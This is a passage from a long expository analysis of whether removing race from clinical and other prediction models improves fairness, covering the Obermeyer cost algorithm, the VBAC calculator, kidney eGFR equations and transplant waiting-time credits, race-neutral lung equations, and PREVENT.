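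The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia than White patients with the same score.

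The score predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' behavior contribute to this difference.

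Adding race would probably have changed little, because the score already predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Its other inputs, including past spending, captured most of the information race could have added. But in a model that used only current illnesses, adding race might well have lowered Black patients' scores, because less was spent on them than on equally ill White patients. The allocation of care would then have been worse even though the model predicted costs more accurately.

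Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the effect of removing inputs on a synthetic version of these data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted future cost. One used 150 inputs covering current health, past spending, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 inputs on current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected for the program had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, regardless of how many places the program had.

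This is better evidence than the felony study because the data include a direct measure of need. But the researchers removed past spending and demographics together, so the comparison can't show whether race, age or past spending caused the harm, and it gives little support for deleting race alone.

### Changing the outcome instead of the inputs

If a better outcome is available, a developer can train on that. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data with race left out, each predicting a different outcome. The table shows the top 3% of patients according to each model:

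| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of costs from emergencies and hospital stays | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost almost doubled the share of Black patients and captured more of the illness, but it missed some expensive patients. The cost model still did reasonably well on every measure of prediction, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed much of a problem.

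The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the same inputs and training method but changed the predicted outcome to a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. No study has directly compared this remedy with removing inputs, but any other remedy could do only a little better on this measure.

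Obermeyer and colleagues also estimated that removing the racial gap in health at each score would raise the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Their own model of chronic conditions achieved a much lower share, probably because the estimate used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which a real score has to predict in advance. Doctors made the final choices for many patients but did little to close the gap. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

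*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) also supports predicting chronic conditions instead of cost. It finds a large difference between the data of Black and White patients in the high-risk group when predicted cost defines the group, but no clear difference when predicted chronic conditions do. Differences remained among lower-risk patients. Counts of chronic conditions can also have label bias. Black patients in the hospital data had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, so their records may understate their illness.

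Developers also need to know how the outcome in a dataset was chosen and produced. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) recommends that documentation for health datasets flag outcomes with a high risk of bias. It gives the use of cost to represent need as an example of an indirect measure.

Sometimes the dispute is over values, and better data would not settle it. One lung cancer model predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Coots and colleagues report concerns that including race in the model could give Black people lower scores because their life expectancy is shorter. Those predictions might be correct, but part of the difference in life expectancy comes from income and living conditions, and a health service might not want to offer people less screening because they have had worse living conditions.

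### The calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean

A recorded outcome can be accurate and still reflect how doctors treated past patients. For many years, US doctors expected women who had given birth by cesarean to do so again. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* (2024) dates the change to the mid-1980s, when evidence emerged that some of these women could safely attempt a vaginal birth. In 2007, a US research network published a calculator that estimated the chance that an attempt would succeed. It used age, body mass index, birth history, the reason for the earlier cesarean, and race and ethnicity. *Automating Racism* (Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its estimates were, on average, 5 to 15 percentage points lower for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients with the same clinical details.

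The calculator's label is whether labor ended in a vaginal birth. Hospitals record this correctly, but the outcome depends partly on when a doctor decides to stop labor and operate. A patient wants to know her chance of a safe vaginal birth with good care. If past patients in her racial group had worse care, or doctors who operated sooner, the race term lowers her score for reasons that may not apply to her. Coots and colleagues think the racial gap probably reflects clinical and nonclinical factors missing from the data, including income, education and access to care.

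Some hospitals used the score as a cut-off for deciding who would have a cesarean. A doctor told Rubashkin and colleagues that one site's policy was to perform a cesarean if the score was below 63%. One patient at a site with cut-offs had a Hispanic mother and a White father, and her score was 40% or 56% depending on which ethnicity the doctor entered. These cut-offs also limit what anyone can learn from later data, because a patient who has a scheduled cesarean can't show that her score was too low.

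Rubashkin and colleagues conclude that the calculator led to fewer attempts at vaginal birth among racial minorities. Their study consisted of interviews with 17 clinicians and 31 patients and recordings of 14 appointments. This is good evidence of how a low score can discourage or prevent an attempt, but it can't measure how often that happened. They also cite a survey in which 40% of nurse-midwives said the doctors they worked with required the calculator, and another 21% reported cut-offs that discouraged or ruled out vaginal birth.

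In 2021, the network replaced the calculator with one that leaves out race and ethnicity, and the AUC stayed at 0.75. But a large error for one group may not show up in the AUC, as happened in the breast cancer study, and Coots and colleagues note that the developers did not report accuracy by race. So it is unclear whether the new scores are too high for Black and Hispanic patients or the old ones were too low.

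The theorem's broader rule can be applied roughly here. If the old calculator's gap was 10 points, keeping race would give the more accurate score when more than 5 of those points would remain if everyone had equally good care, and deleting it would when less than 5 would remain. None of these studies measures how much of the gap would remain.

Errors in either direction could hurt patients. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* (2025) finds that severe complications were more common after a planned cesarean than after a successful vaginal birth among Black and Latinx patients, while the rates were similar among White patients. A score that is too low may therefore harm Black and Latinx patients more. However, patients choose between a planned cesarean and an attempt at vaginal birth, and some attempts end in an unplanned cesarean. In the same study, Black patients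 who had an unplanned cesarean had the highest estimated rate of severe complications of any racial group, so a score that is too high is also dangerous.

Deleting race from the calculator doesn't remove other effects of past care. Rubashkin and colleagues suggest that racism may partly explain why Black and Hispanic patients have more unnecessary first cesareans. The new calculator treats every earlier cesarean as medically necessary, so its predictions may still reflect some of this bias.

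### Choosing inputs with a rubric

The sign condition doesn't identify which of several hundred inputs a developer should keep. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proposes asking experts which factors should matter, then training the model only on those. The researchers tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created a biased record by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting an average of b points from women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

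A common way to train a model on essays and reference letters is to convert them into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Isley and colleagues left out gender as an input, but a simple model could still recover it from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. To measure bias, they rewrote each application in male and female versions, changing names, pronouns and other signs of gender. Their formula for the average advantage of the male version, with the estimates from these data, is

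−0.64 + 2b × 0.91

Switching versions changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man by 0.91. When b is 1, the male version gains about 1.2 points. When b is 2.5, a program that admitted the top 20% would admit almost no women.

The researchers and the admissions staff drew up 396 specific measures for the rubric, such as past coursework, work experience and the content of reference letters, and language models scored every application on them. Gender was much harder to recover from these scores, with an AUC of 0.617, and switching between the male and female versions barely changed the predictions. At every level of bias, the rubric model admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores.

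The other remedies were less successful. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the applications, a model could still recover gender with an AUC of 0.813. Removing gender from the embeddings pushed men's and women's admission rates closer together, although the women in this pool had stronger applications on average. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application removed the measured bias but admitted far fewer women than the rubric did. Even with unbiased scores, the embedding model had favored female versions by 0.64 points, probably because it used gender to make up for relevant information that the embeddings missed. Averaging removed this advantage without supplying the missing information.

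A model that used both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased scores better than a model that used only the rubric, but predicted the true scores worse. The theorem predicts this result if the embeddings add little information about an applicant's quality beyond what the rubric covers.

The test favored the rubric, because the program's admissions staff helped write the rubric and officers' scores also served as the truth. The added bias also depended only on gender, which the rubric largely hides. When Isley and colleagues instead added a bias in favor of economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the quality of the rubric model's admitted class fell as the bias grew. The rubric included an applicant's major, so the model could learn to favor those majors. Even when experts choose relevant inputs, a model trained on biased outcomes may give them the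 wrong weights.

A rubric that leaves out group membership also can't help when membership carries useful information, as Isley and colleagues acknowledge it does for some medical predictions. The diabetes score based only on age and BMI has this problem, even though both inputs are clearly relevant.

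## Race correction in kidney, lung and heart formulas

The birth calculator is one of many clinical tools with a race term. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, listed 13 of them and called on doctors to examine each one. The article prompted a review of race correction across US medicine, and within a few years kidney, lung and heart specialists had all introduced formulas without race. These changes affect who qualifies for a drug, a transplant or a disability payment, so they are a large practical test of deleting a sensitive input.

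Vyas and colleagues were worried both about corrections that lower Black patients' estimated risk and about those that raise it. A heart failure score from the American Heart Association adds 3 points for every patient who is not Black. This makes Black patients seem less likely to die in hospital and could direct specialist care away from them. In a heart surgery calculator, changing a low-risk patient's race from White to Black raises the estimated risk of dying in a bypass operation from 0.492% to 0.586%, which could steer Black patients away from surgery. The two concerns are consistent because a high score brings more care for heart failure but may rule out surgery. Both are mostly about harm that could happen. Vyas and colleagues cite a Boston hospital where Black and Latinx patients with heart failure were less likely than White patients to be admitted to the cardiology service, but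 this doesn't show that the score was the reason.

Some formulas include race corrections that later research did not support. For example, a score for predicting kidney stones assigns 3 of its 13 points for not being Black, but when other researchers tested it on new patients, race did not predict stones.

Vyas and colleagues want doctors to ask whether the evidence for a race correction is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies it, and whether it would relieve health inequities or make them worse. The question about mechanism is the most demanding, and the cancer models that predict better with race would probably fail it, since nobody has fully explained the differences they rely on. Yet a patient near a threshold benefits from an accurate risk estimate even when those differences are unexplained. Vyas and colleagues would answer that unexplained differences often reflect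 racism, and that a correction makes them look like fixed facts. Kidney function is a good test case for these arguments because researchers can measure it directly and see which formula comes closer.

### How the kidney multiplier worked

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in milliliters, adjusted to a standard body size. A value of 90 or more is normal, and a value that stays below 60 means chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR requires giving the patient a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, so laboratories usually calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing.

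Creatinine also depends on things other than the kidneys, such as muscle and diet, so the equations include age and sex. Older ones also included race, because Black participants in the US studies behind them had higher average creatinine than other participants with the same measured GFR. The MDRD equation, which dates from 1999, multiplied Black patients' results by 1.210 in its widely used form. Its successor, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, multiplied them by 1.159. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the 2009 equation is

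eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 2.0 gets an eGFR of 37.6, or 43.6 if the laboratory has recorded him as Black.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) traces the multiplier to a belief that Black people have more muscle on average. Vyas and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on this explanation. The difference in creatinine between Black and other adults also varies between populations. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (An, Mokwatsi and colleagues, 2025) found higher creatinine among Black than non-Black adults in a US survey, but slightly lower creatinine among Black than White adults in a study of healthy South Africans in their twenties. A multiplier estimated from American patients may therefore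 be wrong for Black patients elsewhere.

The multiplier mattered most at thresholds. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR is 20 or below. A White patient with an eGFR of 18 qualified, but for a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test, multiplying by 1.159 gave 20.9, so they had to wait until their kidneys got worse. The same happened at any uncorrected value between about 17.3 and 20. If a patient's uncorrected eGFR falls by 2 a year, crossing that range takes about 16 months.

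### Dropping the multiplier or refitting the equation

There are two ways to take race out of this equation. A laboratory can drop the multiplier and give every patient the value it used to report for patients who were not Black, as some US hospitals did. Or researchers can refit the equation to the original data without race, which changes the weights on creatinine, age and sex. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation is such a refit. For the 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 2.0, dropping the multiplier gives 37.6 and refitting gives 39.9, whatever his race.

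The refitted equation is a blind model. Dropping the multiplier is cruder, because it keeps the weights of an aware model and treats everyone as a member of the same group. The researchers who developed the equations compared them with measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error in each group:

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference between groups |
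|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

For Black patients, the old equation and the refitted one are wrong by almost the same amount in opposite directions. Dropping the race multiplier without refitting makes the error about twice as large. Refitting avoids that increase but makes the equation less accurate for everyone else.

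The two groups' errors differ by 7.6 under both race-free equations, apart from rounding. An equation with the same inputs and no race term can only change how this difference is split between them. The researchers confirmed this by varying the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100%, which changed each group's error but not the difference.

In these data, the old 2009 equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function on average, as news reports often state, but that result depends partly on how the different studies measured GFR. When the researchers adjusted for those methods, the equation had no average error for Black participants and underestimated GFR for the others. With or without the adjustment, its estimates were higher relative to measured GFR for Black participants than for the others, by the same amount. That difference is therefore clearer than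 the overestimate of Black patients' kidney function.

None of these errors is large for a typical patient. With every version, at least 85% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured value. But small shifts in the estimates move many people across the diagnostic threshold. Applied to US survey data, the refitted equation increases the number of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease by about 620,000 and reduces the number of other adults by about 3.15 million. Dropping the multiplier would have added about 1.1 million Black adults without removing anyone.

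In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the refitted equation. Underestimating kidney function slightly is probably better than overestimating it when a patient is close to needing a transplant, because the patient is referred earlier and accrues more time on the waiting list. But the same error can deny a patient a useful drug if that drug is unsafe for people with weak kidneys.

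### Giving back waiting time

On July 27, 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for US transplants, banned eGFR formulas that include race. Hospitals could use any formula without a race variable, according to a presentation by SRTR (2024), the registry that analyzes US transplant data. The ban did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost, so in December 2022 the network's board unanimously approved a second policy to adjust their waiting times. It took effect on January 5, 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

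Under this policy, hospitals had to review the records of Black patients on their waiting lists. If a patient's past eGFR was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it, the hospital could submit that result, and the network would backdate the start of the patient's waiting time to the date of the test.

Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's effects in a paper published in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports their main results. They analyzed 181,314 adults on the waiting list, 56,344 of them Black. The network gave 21,119 candidates extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each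 month. The rate for all other candidates fell at the same pace, so the decline does not indicate that the benefit wore off.

These results measure the effect of a remedy that depended on race. Khazanchi, quoted by Boston Medical Center, calls such policies "reparative approaches". Obayemi and colleagues report that staff at a large transplant center in Chicago received a list of patients who had identified themselves as Black or African American, then searched each patient's medical record for old test results. A hospital that had deleted race from its records could not have drawn up that list. The 5.3 extra transplants per 1,000 listings therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a formula simply stops using race, a change the network had required five months earlier.

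Donor kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list moves others down. Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change for candidates who were not Black. In a commentary quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*, L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University said the findings suggest that the policy did not harm people of other races. But the confidence interval for non-Black candidates runs from a fall of 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings to a rise of 0.7. These candidates outnumbered Black candidates by about 2.2 to 1, so a fall of 1.8 would cancel about three-quarters of Black candidates' gain. The total number of transplants was also growing, which could hide a loss of that size. The policy intends some transfer between patients, because the waiting time it restores had affected their places in the same queue.

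Only about a third of Black candidates got any waiting time back, and in a separate analysis of the policy's first year, described by CU Anschutz, the share was 32% of Black candidates' listings. Some patients could not qualify because doctors discovered their kidney disease only when they needed dialysis. Others may have qualified but had no proof. At the Chicago center, 109 of 274 listed patients gained time, while 104 had no suitable laboratory results that the hospital could access. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died. The patients who gained time got a median of 1.7 years, the same as in the national study, and one got 21 years. The missing results may be at other hospitals or private laboratories, and Obayemi and colleagues suggest paying staff to help patients find them.

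The credit is also only a rough measure of the waiting time each patient lost because of the multiplier. It is calculated as if the patient would have joined the waiting list as soon as a race-free result reached 20. Some would have joined later anyway, because of late referrals or other barriers unrelated to the equation, so they are credited with more time than the multiplier took from them. But patients whose old results are lost get no credit, and neither do those who died before the policy began.

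### Drug doses, cancer trials and the remaining dispute over accuracy

Doctors also use eGFR to decide who can safely take a drug, so a lower value can disadvantage patients by making them ineligible. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (Rungkitwattanakul, Evans and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2009 and 2021 equations in 300 Black patients at a diabetes clinic in Washington, D.C. The average eGFR fell from about 82 to 75, but only one patient lost eligibility for metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes. In a simulation of 10,000 patients based on the clinic's data, 117 became ineligible to start dapagliflozin or finerenone, drugs that slow kidney disease.

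That is a small loss, but most patients in this clinic had nearly normal kidneys. The effect would be larger among people with advanced kidney disease, who are closer to the cut-offs and have the most to gain from the two drugs. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues found that, in their simulation, adjusting the estimate to each patient's body size, which many experts recommend for drug decisions, more than made up for the loss. By contrast, the 2021 equation raises the estimates of patients who are not Black, so some may receive a drug or a dose that their kidneys can't handle.

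In cancer care, a low eGFR can exclude a patient from a clinical trial or from cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with bladder cancer who needs a GFR of at least 60 to receive cisplatin. The 2021 creatinine equation puts the patient below 60, but direct measurement and an equation that adds a second blood test both give a value above 60. Black patients are more likely to face this now than before 2021, because the new equation tends to give them values that are too low.

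Countries have also chosen different equations. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the European laboratory federation still supports the 2009 equation but without separate values for Black patients, who are a smaller share of the population in Europe. This keeps the estimates accurate for most Europeans, but the same "multiplier dropped" version gave estimates that were 7.1 too low for Black participants in the largely American comparison. The error will be smaller in Europe if the creatinine difference is smaller among Black Europeans. Because the equations differ, a Black patient may have a lower eGFR in Paris than in Boston from the same blood test.

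### Lung function

The dispute over lung function is about what counts as normal. In a spirometry test, the patient blows into a machine that directly measures how much air the lungs can hold and how fast they can push it out. Doctors divide the result by the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and use this "percent of predicted" to judge whether the patient has a disease and how severe it is. Vyas and colleagues report that US machines lowered the expected value by 10 to 15% for Black patients and by 4 to 6% for Asian patients. The practice has an ugly history, since defenders of slavery once used lung measurements to argue that Black people were physically deficient.

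Suppose a healthy White man of a certain age and height can breathe out 4.0 liters in one second. A 15% correction lowers the expected value for a Black man to 3.4 liters. A race-neutral equation might expect 3.7 liters from both. The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays disability compensation when this measurement is 80% of the expected value or less. In this invented example, the rule treats two veterans as follows:

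| Veteran | Measured | Percent of predicted, race-based | Percent of predicted, race-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.8 liters | 82% (no payment) | 76% (payment) |
| White | 3.1 liters | 78% (payment) | 84% (no payment) |

The race-based values compare each man with healthy people of his own race, while the race-neutral values compare both men with the same standard. A man's two values can therefore differ even though his lungs have not changed.

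In 2022, the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published a race-neutral equation that in effect averages the expected values of different racial groups. It is therefore close to an averaged model. US and European lung societies endorse it. A team led from Harvard projected its effects on 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79, in a study that Harvard Medical School's *New analysis estimates the effects of race-neutral lung function testing* summarizes. Compared with the race-based equations from 2012, the new equation would change:

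| Decision | People affected |
|---|---|
| Whether the person has a breathing impairment | 12.5 million |
| Medical impairment rating, used in compensation claims | 8.16 million |
| Fitness to work as a firefighter | 2.28 million |
| Severity grade of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 2.05 million |
| Military disability compensation | 413,000 |

Removing race from lung function formulas would raise findings of nonobstructive impairment by 141% among Black people and lower them by 69% among White people. In this type of impairment, the lungs take in or push out too little air without a clear sign of blocked airways. Findings of obstruction, the pattern typical of asthma, would rise in both groups. The increases would be about 110,000 Black, 349,000 Hispanic and 2.1 million White people, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2024). Annual disability payments would rise by more than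 $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs expects a smaller effect, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

Removing race from lung function formulas lowers the percentage of predicted function reported for Black patients, which can help them in some decisions and hurt them in others. A lower percentage can lead to an earlier diagnosis, more treatment and a disability payment, but it can also disqualify someone from firefighting. Surgeons use the percentage to judge whether a patient with lung cancer can manage after losing part of a lung, so a lower value could rule out an operation that might cure the cancer. These effects tend to go the other way for White patients.

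Accuracy doesn't settle which equation is better. The Harvard team compared how well each one ranked people by their chance of later lung disease, hospital care or death, and the scores differed by at most 0.011 on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1. This small difference is useful evidence against the claim that doctors need the race correction to predict illness. But ranking people accurately doesn't establish where the line between normal and impaired should be, and the position of that line determines who gets a diagnosis or a payment.

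Supporters of race-based lung equations argue that a healthy person should not be diagnosed with lung disease for having smaller lungs than average. Critics argue that polluted air, poor nutrition and bad housing can also reduce lung size. If these are more common among Black Americans, a race-specific standard treats the damage as normal. This is a form of label bias, because the "healthy" people used to define the standard may already have suffered harm. A race-neutral standard avoids treating that harm as normal, but it leads to some false alarms among Black patients and some missed disease among White patients.

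A 2025 article by Khazanchi and others calls for a remedy for patients whose past lung results may have made their disability ratings or workers' compensation too low, according to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group that has switched to the race-neutral equation. If the original lung measurement in liters survives, correcting a past result should be easier than it is for kidneys, because anyone can divide the measurement by a new expected value.

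### The PREVENT heart equations

When heart specialists dropped race from their risk equations, they also added other information. The older US equations for heart attack and stroke had separate versions for Black and White people. In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced PREVENT, which also predicts heart failure. Its equations, for adults aged 30 to 79, have separate versions for women and men but do not use race. They add eGFR to the usual inputs, such as blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Doctors can also enter a long-term measure of blood sugar, the amount of protein in the urine, and an index of social deprivation based on the patient's zip code.

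Because so much changed at once, comparing old and new scores can't isolate the effect of removing race. PREVENT gives most people a lower risk than the older equations, largely because it was fitted to data from more recent patients. A Black patient who no longer qualifies for a statin may have lost eligibility because of the newer data, the missing race term, or both. A fair test would fit PREVENT twice to the same data, with and without race, and compare the decisions at the threshold doctors use. Coots and colleagues' net benefit results suggest the difference would be small, since including race changed few statin decisions with the older heart score.

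Race still slightly affects a person's PREVENT score through the kidney input. PREVENT uses the 2021 creatinine equation, which tends to give Black patients a lower eGFR than other patients with the same measured kidney function, and a lower eGFR raises the predicted heart risk.

### Measuring what race stood in for

A developer can remove race from a formula and try to keep the information it carries by measuring whatever made race useful and entering that instead. This option is often overlooked in the dispute over deletion, but PREVENT's deprivation index and the second blood test for kidney function are attempts at it. If it works, the model will be as accurate for patients as an aware model, without using race. A simple check is to add race back to the equation alongside the new measurement, which should not improve the predictions.

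Using cystatin C reduces or removes the need for a race term in kidney equations. Nearly all cells produce this protein, and the kidneys remove it from the blood. Unlike creatinine, it does not depend on muscle or diet. When researchers fitted equations with race, the multiplier for Black patients was 1.159 with creatinine alone and 1.080 with both creatinine and cystatin C. The equation with cystatin C alone needs no race term. Compared with measured GFR, its estimates were 0.1 mL/min/1.73 m² too high for Black participants and 0.7 too low for the others.

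For individual patients, cystatin C alone is no more reliable than creatinine, so it works best when the two are combined. A race-free equation with both tests was 0.1 too low for Black participants and 2.9 too high for the others. This difference of 3.0 was about the same as with the old race-based equation. About 91% of the combined equation's estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value, compared with about 87% for the race-free creatinine equation. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, found that equations combining the two tests had an average error of 1.8 in both Black and non-Black people. The confidence interval for Black people was wide, so the true errors could differ.

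Body measurements have failed to replace race in creatinine equations. If muscle explains the difference in creatinine between Black patients and others, measuring muscle should remove the need for race. Hsu and colleagues tested this in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Kidney Function in CKD* (2021) and found that body composition and other measures that affect creatinine did not account for the difference. Percentage of African ancestry, estimated from DNA, could replace recorded race in the equation, but leaving out both made the creatinine-based estimates worse for Black patients, as Physician's Weekly also reports. Using cystatin C worked even though no one had found out why creatinine differs, because the unknown cause hardly affects cystatin C.

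This partly answers Vyas and colleagues' demand for a causal mechanism. Developers can sometimes replace a race term without knowing why it helps, but they need to test the replacement, because a plausible one such as muscle mass may not work.

Cystatin C estimates can also be distorted by smoking, inflammation, obesity, thyroid disease and steroid drugs. Costa e Silva and colleagues describe a study of 1,200 cancer patients that compared estimates with measured GFR at different body weights. Among very thin patients, the creatinine equation overestimated GFR by 16.8 and the cystatin C equation by 1.4. Among obese patients, the creatinine equation overestimated it by 4.5, while the cystatin C equation underestimated it by 6.9. For a thin patient with cancer, low muscle mass can therefore cause a much larger error than including or omitting a race term. If smoking or obesity is more common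 in one racial group, using cystatin C could also create a new difference between groups.

The other obstacle is cost. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that US kidney societies recommended the 2021 creatinine equation because cystatin C tests are relatively expensive and not widely available. In the US survey data, An and colleagues found that using creatinine alone instead of both tests put 25% of Black adults in a worse stage of kidney function, compared with 13% of other adults. Even the two tests together only estimate kidney function, so some of these people may really be in the worse stage. Still, a Black patient near an important threshold has more reason to ask for the cystatin C test.

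Genes can sometimes replace race in a formula too. The Kidney Donor Risk Index, which predicts whether a donated kidney will fail, gives a worse score to kidneys from Black donors. Vyas and colleagues cite a proposal to replace race with variants of the APOL1 gene. Kidneys from Black donors without the risky variants would then no longer get a worse score because of race. This matters for patients too, because Black patients are more likely to receive kidneys from Black donors and already wait longer.

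The case for the deprivation index in PREVENT is weaker. The index describes average conditions in a patient's zip code, so a poor person in a rich area gets a low value. In a segregated city, it is also correlated with race. Some of its weight could therefore come from the omitted race term instead of from poverty, which developers could check by adding race back. The index improves predictions only slightly overall, which doesn't show that it replaces what race contributed for Black patients. It may still be worth including if poverty raises heart risk in every racial group.

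The race-neutral lung equation still uses age, sex and height, but it drops race without replacing it and averages the remaining difference across everyone. Pollution exposure or childhood nutrition might explain some of that difference, but including them would repeat the old problem by lowering the expected value for people who grew up with dirty air and treating their smaller lungs as normal. Measuring the cause of a difference helps when race was correcting a distorted test, as with creatinine, but it can defeat the purpose of the test when the cause is itself the harm that doctors want to detect.

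### Old values in new models

Hospitals have changed their formulas, but developers train new prediction models on records that still contain years of race-corrected results. A developer who deletes the race column may still have an eGFR column in which every older result for a Black patient was multiplied by 1.159 or 1.210.

This also lets a model recover race exactly. If the data include creatinine, age, sex and the old eGFR, anyone can calculate the 2009 equation's result without the race multiplier. Dividing the recorded eGFR by that result gives 1 for most patients and 1.159 for Black patients. The old eGFR therefore encodes race redundantly, just as "ideal body weight" encodes a surgical patient's sex.

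The change of formula can also look like a change in health. The 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 2.0 had an eGFR of 43.6 before his hospital adopted the 2021 equation and 39.9 afterwards. A model used to detect falling kidney function would record a drop of 3.7 even though his creatinine had not changed. If he were White, his eGFR would have risen from 37.6 to 39.9, which would look like an improvement. Such a model could raise false alarms about Black patients and miss real declines in others.

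Developers can fix these columns if the original measurements survive. They can recalculate every eGFR from creatinine, age and sex with a single equation, and every lung result from the measured liters. They should also record which equation produced each stored value. But the necessary data are often missing. In the search for old test results at the Chicago transplant center, 104 of 274 patients had no usable record.

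Decisions that doctors based on the old values are harder to correct than the values themselves. A Black patient with a recorded eGFR of 62 would have had about 53 without the multiplier. The patient's record may therefore show no diagnosis of kidney disease, no referral to a specialist and a late date for joining the transplant list. A model trained to predict diagnosis or referral will learn those delays as facts about patients' health. Deleting race doesn't remove this bias, because the bias is in the label. Recalculating eGFR doesn't remove it either unless the developer also replaces the label, for example with measured kidney function or later kidney failure.

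Written notes have the same problem. A doctor may have written "normal lung function" after comparing a Black patient with the lower standard, and a language model can't recalculate the result if the note doesn't give the measurement in liters. Language models also learn from textbooks and articles published before 2021, so they may still apply the multiplier when calculating an eGFR. Developers can test for this by giving a model the same creatinine, age and sex with different races and checking whether the answer changes.

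## Reasons to leave the attribute out even when it improves prediction

Many opponents of race-based formulas accept that using race sometimes makes predictions more accurate. They object for reasons that error rates and net benefit don't reflect, and those reasons are stronger for some decisions than for others.

### Equal treatment

Most people agree that a decision maker should treat two people alike if they are alike in every relevant respect. Defenders of blind models add that race is never relevant. On this view, if two patients have the same age and BMI, a clinic should test both for diabetes or neither. A model that uses race breaks this rule when it recommends a test for an Asian patient but not for a White patient of the same age and BMI.

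US lawyers call this principle anticlassification. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) contrasts it with antisubordination, which judges a policy by its effect on disadvantaged groups. In the paper's example, a public university gives every applicant from an underrepresented minority 20 extra points out of 100. This is discrimination under anticlassification because the university sorts applicants by race, but it may be acceptable under antisubordination because it reduces inequality.

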